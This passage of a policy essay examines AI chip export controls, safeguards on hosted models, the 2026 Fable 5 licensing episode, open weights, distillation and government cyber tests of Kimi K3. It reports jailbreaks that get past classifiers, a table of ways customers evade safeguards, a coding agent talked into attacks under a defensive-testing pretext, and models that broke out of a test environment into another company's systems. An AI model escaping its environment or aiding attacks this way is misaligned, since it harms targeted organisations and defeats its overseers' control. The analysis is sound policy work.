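The United States has also loosened its own chip rules for China, the country they were mainly meant to restrict. After the October 2023 limits, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then allowed sales again that summer. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it, which kept sales low.

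In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and required customer screening. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the rule also capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to American customers and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. Because the chips entered the United States on their way to China, the government could charge a 25% import tariff on them.

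From December 2025 to May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional data cited in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*. But by November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

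The chips in Hong Kong have a combined TPP of about 9.5 billion, more than seven times that of DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Huawei chips. Beijing kept this computing power from its own companies during a shortage, apparently to make them buy Chinese chips and depend less on American ones. It may also have been bargaining for better terms.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. It didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Three days later Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of these sales, has since returned as chief executive, but by early December Nvidia had not announced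 that shipments would resume.

### What this asks of partners

The H200 policy makes it harder to persuade other governments to restrict their own companies' sales. Washington wants the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing machines in advanced Chinese chip factories. A Dutch official could reasonably ask why ASML should lose that business when American officials have approved hundreds of thousands of finished chips for Chinese companies. The United States also collects the tariff on those chips, while the Netherlands gets no compensation for the lost business.

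American officials can fairly argue that an AI chip lasts only a few years, whereas a lithography machine can produce chips for much longer and helps China do without foreign suppliers. Selling the chips while withholding the machines could therefore be a coherent policy, if Washington kept to it. But its partners have seen it allow, block and again allow sales of the H20, and publish the AI Diffusion Rule, leave it unenforced and then replace it.

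Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that this inconsistency makes planning deeply uncertain for supply-chain partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. The partners had reservations even before these reversals. Kilcrease's *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025) notes that Japan and the Netherlands never matched some American controls, such as the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

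The United States spent three years getting the other nuclear suppliers to consent to a trade exception for India. It needed no such consent to sell the H200, because there is no common rule for AI chips.

### Would rivals fill the gap?

Nvidia argues that strict controls give away markets that American firms could keep. In April 2026 Huang said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

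ITIF, a Washington think tank focused on technology and competitiveness, has made the fullest case. Its *Export Controls on AI Chips* opposed the AI Diffusion Rule's national caps, which would have affected more than 140 countries. ITIF expected a foreign competitor to meet any demand left unmet by the caps and then be well placed to win later orders. The competitor could do this even with weaker chips, because buyers could use more of them. American firms would lose revenue that pays for research on their next chips. ITIF recommended that the government control the largest clusters, those of 100,000 chips or more, instead of the total number of chips in each country.

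The drone trade supports this argument. American restrictions didn't stop the weapons from spreading, and buyers faced fewer conditions on how they used them. A government that sells with moderate safeguards may therefore achieve more than one that demands strict safeguards and loses the order.

Supporters of controls reply that a rival needs spare chips to take the market. Huawei ships only about 3% of the AI computing power shipped by the major designers, so even if it doubled its output and exported the whole increase, foreign buyers would get very little. Every chip it exported would also leave one fewer for Chinese AI developers. Because Huawei can already sell everything it makes, an Nvidia H200 sold to China adds to Chinese computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

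Nvidia is also short of chips, which weakens the claim that controls cost it revenue. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule on overseas data centres might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. According to the same article, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If Kress is right, controls currently affect who gets Nvidia's chips more than how many it sells.

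Much of the Chinese market may be closing to American firms in any case. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of their home market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. Lifting American controls might not have kept the market open, because Beijing held back the H200 even when Washington was willing to sell it. Critics can still say the controls created this demand for Chinese chips.

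For now, supporters of controls have the stronger case, and Huawei's own statements are their best evidence. ITIF's argument would be stronger if Huawei's output outgrew Chinese demand while its chips kept improving. The most useful figure would be the share of refused or abandoned orders for American chips that a Chinese company then fills. If Chinese firms fill 2 of every 100 such orders, the controls lose little of their effect, but if they fill 50, the controls mostly move buyers to a supplier with fewer safeguards. It would also help to know how many chips Huawei exports each quarter and what a buyer abroad pays, including electricity, for the same useful computing power from each supplier. The length of Nvidia's waiting list matters too, because a lost order will reduce Nvidia's revenue once the list is gone.

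Few of these figures are public. Governments could collect the first by asking exporters to report orders that buyers dropped because of the conditions, then checking what those buyers installed instead.

### Could China be brought inside?

China already has many of the legal powers that common conditions would require. It requires export licences for minerals such as gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. In December 2024 it banned exports of these three to the United States, along with any dual-use exports to American military users. It also ordered stricter checks on who would use Chinese graphite and for what. In April 2025 it added controls on seven rare earth elements. Buyers have few alternative sources of primary low-purity gallium, because China produces 99% of the world's supply, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits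 Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

China has used these controls largely as a bargaining tool. It banned exports to the United States soon after Washington expanded its chip controls, then suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027, close to the truce's end on 10 January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on exports to American military users remains in force. The United States has bargained similarly with the H200. Neither government has given the other much reason to expect its conditions to last beyond the next deal.

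Their talks on AI have so far dealt with safety and military use. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officials discussed using an emergency mechanism to notify each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA reported in mid-November that it was not yet working. They also planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced models.

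Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither side announced common conditions for exporting chips or models. Three days before the meeting, the United States had issued its new rule on overseas data centres, and China had threatened countermeasures.

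China is unlikely to join an agreement whose main purpose is to keep advanced chips from China. If Larch worked for the Chinese army, China would not help block its orders. But it might help if Larch were renting computing power to a terrorist group or a criminal gang, since those threaten China too. The Cold War superpowers likewise began cooperating on nuclear weapons by trying to keep them from countries that neither wanted armed. The American and Chinese governments could start by requiring buyers in other countries to adopt safeguards against such groups, including customer checks and protection against theft.

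Any such agreement would have to apply its limits to whole orders, as would a no-undercut rule for chips. Otherwise China could sell chips that fall just below the limit, as it did with drones.

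## Conditions on models served over the internet

If Larch only wants to use an AI model, it doesn't need to buy or rent chips. It can open an account with the developer of a hosted model, send questions over the internet and pay for the answers. Limits on chip orders would not affect this purchase. But the developer's computers handle every question, so the developer can enforce conditions for as long as Larch is a customer.

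### What developers ask of their customers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict conditions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers screen users' requests and the model's replies. When a request looks like part of a cyberattack, a classifier blocks it and an older model answers instead. The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, so a user who finds a way around them, known as a jailbreak, may get answers only to those requests.

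Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a trusted-access programme for organisations that defend computer systems. In biology, Anthropic has used classifiers against weapons-related requests since May 2025, and can exempt vetted customers whose legitimate research would trigger them.

| Condition | Example | How a customer might evade it |
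|---|---|---|
| Limits by country and owner | Anthropic refuses customers in China, and companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms | Buy through a company with other owners |
| Blocked requests | Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Find a jailbreak |
| Stored records | Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse | Split a task between several developers |
| Trusted access | Only approved organisations can use Mythos 5 | Borrow or steal an approved account |

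Developers may still catch customers who evade these conditions. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the group persuaded Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's safeguards failed to prevent the attacks, but it could detect them because the agent ran on its service. A developer that had published the model's weights could not have observed the activity in this way.

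These conditions also burden honest customers. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users found the safeguards too broad and that storing their data carried "real costs for us with customers". A bank that doesn't want its data stored for a month can move to another developer within days. Hosted models are therefore open to the same undercutting as Alder's vessel, except that each developer, not its government, usually decides which safeguards to demand.

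### The first control on weights

The US government first put a legal control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which added export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 to the US control list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), this entry covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. About 30,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take roughly three months to perform that many operations.

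Sending such weights abroad required a licence. Officials would by default approve applications for the 18 favoured places and deny them for everywhere else. Companies based in the favoured places could receive weights without a licence if they met security requirements, even at their data centres in most other countries. The control also applied to closed models that foreign developers had trained on chips covered by US rules, so a French company's model could have needed an American licence.

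Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models no more capable than the best model with published weights. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models whenever someone published a new best model, even if the publisher was Chinese.

BIS put no new limits on using a model over the internet, which it saw as a way to share the benefits of advanced models while keeping their weights secure. It never enforced the control on weights. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule deleted that control, along with the provision on foreign-trained models.

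### Nineteen days in June

The 2025 control would have left foreign customers free to use Fable 5. But on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to foreign persons who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the order came with a threat of criminal charges.

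Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China. It had never used one so broadly. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide, including for Americans.

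The government had learned of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. In his letter, Lutnick described the danger as use by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

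Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim. If Anthropic was right, the letter removed a service with strong safeguards while several other models that could find the same flaws remained available.

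Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter from Lutnick, sent on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order is understandable because Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, while Fable 5 was for the general public.

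Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks. Anthropic restored access the next day. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for tests and quick warnings about jailbreaks.

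Other developers learned little about how to avoid a similar letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic had to work out the conditions in private meetings after it had already lost its customers, whereas a country that wants a reactor can read the conditions in the nuclear guidelines in advance.

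### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI met the government's conditions before the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, also on 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI had told the government who the partners were. It called the arrangement a short-term step and, according to Axios, said such government reviews were not sustainable.

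Officially, these reviews are voluntary. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can give national security agencies up to 30 days' early access to their most cyber-capable models. The order gives the government no power to approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. Ten days later, Lutnick's letter showed that the government could still stop a release through export controls. A developer that turns down a voluntary review now has to consider that possibility.

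The administration finalised a framework for the reviews in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about it. An ally that wanted to ask the same of its own developers would therefore have no published text to copy.

### Whether an answer is an export

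Lutnick's letter depended on an unsettled legal claim. US export law covers sending controlled items abroad and "releasing" controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a user who types a question and reads the answer has received any such technology or code.

The case against this is strong. The user never sees the model's weights or code, and BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. The rules on deemed exports also leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that companies had long relied on three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that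 using software in the cloud is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress still hasn't passed, also suggests that BIS lacks this power.

The government could argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because users can partly copy the model by training another on its answers. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that an individual answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. Instructions for building Alder's vessel might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers. A licensing system for answers would also have to judge each one in seconds.

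The specific provision Lutnick used was also a poor fit. It concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the letter also required licences for Canadians and Japanese. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, so the court may have little reason to rule on them.

Whether using a hosted model counts as an export matters for any agreement among suppliers. If it doesn't, Larch never applies for a licence, so Alder's government has no refusal to report to Birch's. Governments could still agree on conditions for hosted models, but they would need a different legal basis, such as a licence for the developer.

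### Buyers who want to be sure of their supply

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning and had no contractual remedy. The loss left a gap in the defences of organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. On 17 June, five days after the letter, political leaders met the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian, France. President Macron continued those talks at a meeting in November that produced the Paris Call, a joint declaration on AI safety.

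Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can build their own frontier models. The cost of training one rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. They suggest that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources regionally and keep open-weight models in reserve.

Falling back on an open-weight model still means worse results in demanding work. In July, British and American government testers compared Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, with the best American closed models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 also did not take control of the target program in any of 41 tests, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20. The testers found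 that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

A buyer may accept the weaker model anyway if it fears another sudden withdrawal. Suppose a hosted model is worth $100,000 a month to a bank and an open-weight substitute is worth $85,000, after running costs. If losing the hosted model overnight would cost the bank $300,000, it should switch once it thinks the chance of this exceeds 5% a month. If three months' notice reduced the loss to $50,000, the bank should keep the hosted model unless the chance exceeded 30%. Governments can therefore keep buyers inside a system of safeguards by giving notice and publishing the terms, even if they sometimes have to cut off access.

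It's hard to say how many buyers switched because of the June letter. Nineteen days is a short time to replace a supplier, and open-weight models were already popular because they are cheap. But a buyer that downloads a model to escape Washington's decisions is also no longer covered by the classifiers, stored records and customer checks, even if it had no objection to them.

Buying from a European developer only partly protects a customer from US controls. The 2025 control, since deleted, showed that the US government could claim authority over a closed model in France because of the chips used to train it, and a future administration could revive that claim.

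### When a rival drops its safeguards

Developers have also planned for being undercut by rivals. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

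Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar footnote. If a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little to the total risk. It would then say so and press the US government for regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

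These clauses are close to the opposite of a no-undercut rule, because they let a developer loosen its terms after a rival has acted.

If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, blocking the same requests on a hosted one mostly inconveniences honest customers. BIS used this argument when it exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, and Anthropic used it in June when it pointed to Kimi K2.7. The argument is sensible, but it holds only if the downloadable model is as dangerous as the hosted one. Kimi K3, for example, could do some of what the best closed models could do, but not the hardest parts.

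The clauses could also lead developers to weaken their safeguards in steps. Suppose three developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and an outsider releases a comparable model that blocks 20%. One developer cuts its rate to 80%. The second decides that 80% is now normal and cuts its own to 70%, and the third follows. Each remains more protective than the outsider, yet their customers can do much more harm than before. OpenAI's check on overall risk should catch this, but OpenAI carries out the check. The United States loosened its drone rules in much the same way after China began selling drones, though China has yet to win a comparable share of the market for hosted models.

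The simple model of undercutting gives some reason for hope about hosted models. Here n is roughly the number of developers, because each sets most of its own conditions. With five equal developers, a promise to keep safeguards holds if δᵏ is at least 0.8. Customers pay month by month, so a round can be as short as a month. A developer that discounts the future at 5% a year would gain from cheating only if nobody noticed for about four and a half years.

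But AI developers may be far less patient than that. A developer that expects a short lead to decide who dominates the industry might discount the future at 50% a year, and would then gain from cheating that stayed hidden for seven months. Its rivals' only obvious way to punish it is also to drop their own safeguards, which would expose the public to the extra risk.

Developers also lack a common measure of how well safeguards such as classifiers work, comparable to total processing performance (TPP) for chips. Anthropic is drafting part of such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They propose to score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If several developers published these scores, outsiders could see whose safeguards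 were weakening.

### The pledges of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on how models behave, staff who check the controls, outside auditors, and a board committee that reviews the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

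The signatories later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These standards are the closest the signatories come to a shared minimum, but because they are "internal", each company may end up writing its own. The four layers deal with how companies supervise their models and include no conditions that every customer must meet.

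Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call of 9 November with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports, though the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

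ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. The signatories will create a common framework for evaluating models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection. Developers will let qualified outsiders test their advanced models and will make sure the models can be interrupted. Governments and developers will warn each other about serious incidents.

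None of the commitments ABC Color lists is a promise not to undercut other signatories. A signatory could serve a customer that another had turned away, or loosen its safeguards to win business, without consulting anyone. The French presidency's announcement also included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The shared collection of test results could still help if it covered safeguards as well as capabilities. Rivals, customers and journalists would then soon learn if a developer had weakened its safeguards. The supplier regimes have never made approvals this visible, and most of their members keep them private. But the collection would leave out Google's models unless Google chose to take part, and a developer that feared a bad result could keep it out by calling it sensitive.

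### What competition law allows

Companies that want to go further have to consider competition law. In the United States, an agreement between rivals can be illegal even if it doesn't mention prices, for instance if they jointly refuse to deal with a customer. Good intentions are a weak defence. An engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and exceptions are up to Congress.

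A promise to keep certain safeguards is easier to defend than that ban, since developers could still compete on price and quality. The promise would have to set a minimum and leave every developer free to exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers could face similar legal trouble if they agreed on exactly how strict their classifiers should be.

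Sharing information about attacks carries less antitrust risk. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. A common scale for rating jailbreaks should also be acceptable if it is public and open to smaller developers. An agreement on when to release new models would be much harder to justify, because it would directly limit what customers can buy.

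Denial notices are difficult when companies send them to each other. Suppose one developer refuses Larch access to a model with strong cyber skills because it suspects a link to a foreign army. If it warns the other developers and they all agree to refuse too, Larch could call this an illegal boycott. If the suspicion is wrong, Larch will also have lost every major supplier, with nobody to appeal to. The developers could instead report refusals to a government office, which would check the evidence and decide whether to warn the rest. Each developer would then decide for itself whether to refuse, as governments do under the Australia Group's rules.

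The current US authorities may be suspicious of anything broader. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that form an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. The commission is also investigating several leading AI companies. White House encouragement would not exempt a pledge from competition law, but Congress could pass an exemption or require every developer to adopt the same minimum safeguards.

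Anthropic has asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such a law would protect a careful American company from being undercut by less careful American rivals. It would do little about a foreign developer that publishes its weights, because customers can run those models without an account that the developer could close.

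## Weights that can be copied

Suppose Larch has lost its chip order in two countries and its account with a developer of hosted models. It can still download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot at first only hosted the model, then released the weights under a custom licence. Larch can run the model on chips it already owns without having to tell anyone what it wants the model for.

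The supplier regimes' methods all depend on a transaction that someone can refuse or inspect. A denial notice names a consignee, but a developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't choose who downloads them. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but they have little chance of finding a copy of the weights on a hard drive. The developer can't cut off the service either, because Larch runs the model itself. A single release makes the weights permanently available to every buyer, including those that every other supplier has refused.

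In the simple model of undercutting, quick detection helps an agreement hold. Publication is easy to detect because the developer announces it, but retaliation cannot undo it. The threat of losing customers is also a weak deterrent to a company that gives its product away. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their models, and gained trust and users around the world.

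### The exemption for published software

Export law mostly doesn't restrict published files. General notes in Wassenaar's control lists exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that people can pass them on with no restrictions other than copyright. The US export regulations have a similar exemption for published software and technology. Both exemptions make sense because a government can't usefully license a textbook and scientists need to share their results.

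Under the exemption, a developer could need a licence to send controlled weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to post the same file for the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the short-lived US control on closed weights, ECCN 4E091, gave countries facing chip caps a reason to publish the models they trained on American chips. CSIS expected China, the most prolific publisher, to benefit.

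Governments could narrow the exemption. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement this would need the consent of every member, including Russia, but any country can change its own rules, as the United States did for encryption in 1996.

### The encryption precedent

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition. American companies could easily export programs with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, but usually not stronger ones. Many companies therefore sold a weaker version abroad than at home.

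In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the export controls did not cover printed matter.

At the end of 1996, the US government moved commercial encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department's export rules. The new rules expressly excluded encryption software from the exemption for published material, so a programmer needed a licence to post it on a public website.

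Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had already sued for the right to publish an encryption program he wrote as a graduate student. He argued that programmers exchange ideas in source code, so requiring a licence to publish it was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. A federal appeals panel agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. The court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but his case left no binding precedent. In April 2000 another appeals court held that the constitution protects source code, though it left the government some room to regulate it.

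Washington also tried to get other suppliers to adopt similar limits. In December 1998 Wassenaar's members agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, which had been exempt as software on general sale. They kept the exemption for public-domain software, so free encryption programs stayed outside the common controls. In return for the new control, they freed all products with keys of up to 56 bits, though encryption of that strength was no longer safe. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in under three days.

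The compromise lasted about two years. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, which gave American companies good evidence for their complaint that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. In January 2000 the United States allowed exports of retail encryption of any strength after a one-time review, and let programmers post source code if they notified the government. Wassenaar dropped its 64-bit limit that December.

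Weights spread easily, as encryption software does. Moonshot cannot recall Kimi K3, just as Zimmermann could not recall PGP. In both cases, foreign suppliers were ready to serve buyers who disliked American terms.

Model weights and encryption software differ much more in how people make them. A good programmer with a textbook and an ordinary computer could write strong encryption, and the user could run it on a similar machine. The largest Chinese training runs have taken about 2×10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. That is roughly three months' work for 6,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. Few organisations can do this, and they depend on chips from a handful of factories.

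Running a large model also takes scarce hardware. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Larch would need at least 35 of them just to hold the model. CSIS's figures imply a price of about $25,000 a chip, so 35 would cost around $875,000. A company or a well-funded criminal gang could afford this, but most individuals couldn't. The barrier falls with time, because models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models from a year or less earlier, according to a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

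Bernstein's argument is also weaker for weights, because people read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody learns much by reading trillions of numbers. A court might still protect the publication of weights, since researchers use them to study how models behave.

### Theft and distillation

Thieves can also copy the weights of a closed model, which gives them the whole model without the classifiers and customer checks around it. A government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so the theft might give only one dangerous user access. But the stolen model could also leak or be published, and it would then be as hard to recall as any other open model.

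Public evidence of such thefts is thin. The most relevant case of 2026 was an accident that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards, had broken out of their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The incident shows that AI can break into a company that stores models, but not that anyone stole a closed model.

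Developers can slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold their weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required the most trusted data-centre operators to do this for advanced weights. At 1 gigabyte an hour, a thief would need 83 days to copy a 2-terabyte file, which gives security staff time to notice. Chinese officials are also worried about theft, and in July they discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

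Through distillation, a developer can acquire some of a stronger model's abilities, though not its weights, without breaking into any systems. It trains its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have looked like ordinary busy customers.

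VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes further accusations. In September Anthropic reported more distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. OpenAI linked part of another attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

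Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies, so they have an interest in making the charge. Their counts are evidence of attempts to extract abilities, not of how much any published model gained. Still, customer checks on a hosted model protect more than the service itself, because a developer that fails to spot false accounts may, through distillation, help train a model that anyone can download.

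### What the government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot released the weights, and found it well behind the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how they measured this.

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It has 41 tasks, all based on recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model that had been the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks until then, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best closed models did so about half the time.

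The simulated company network in the other test, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two strongest closed models.

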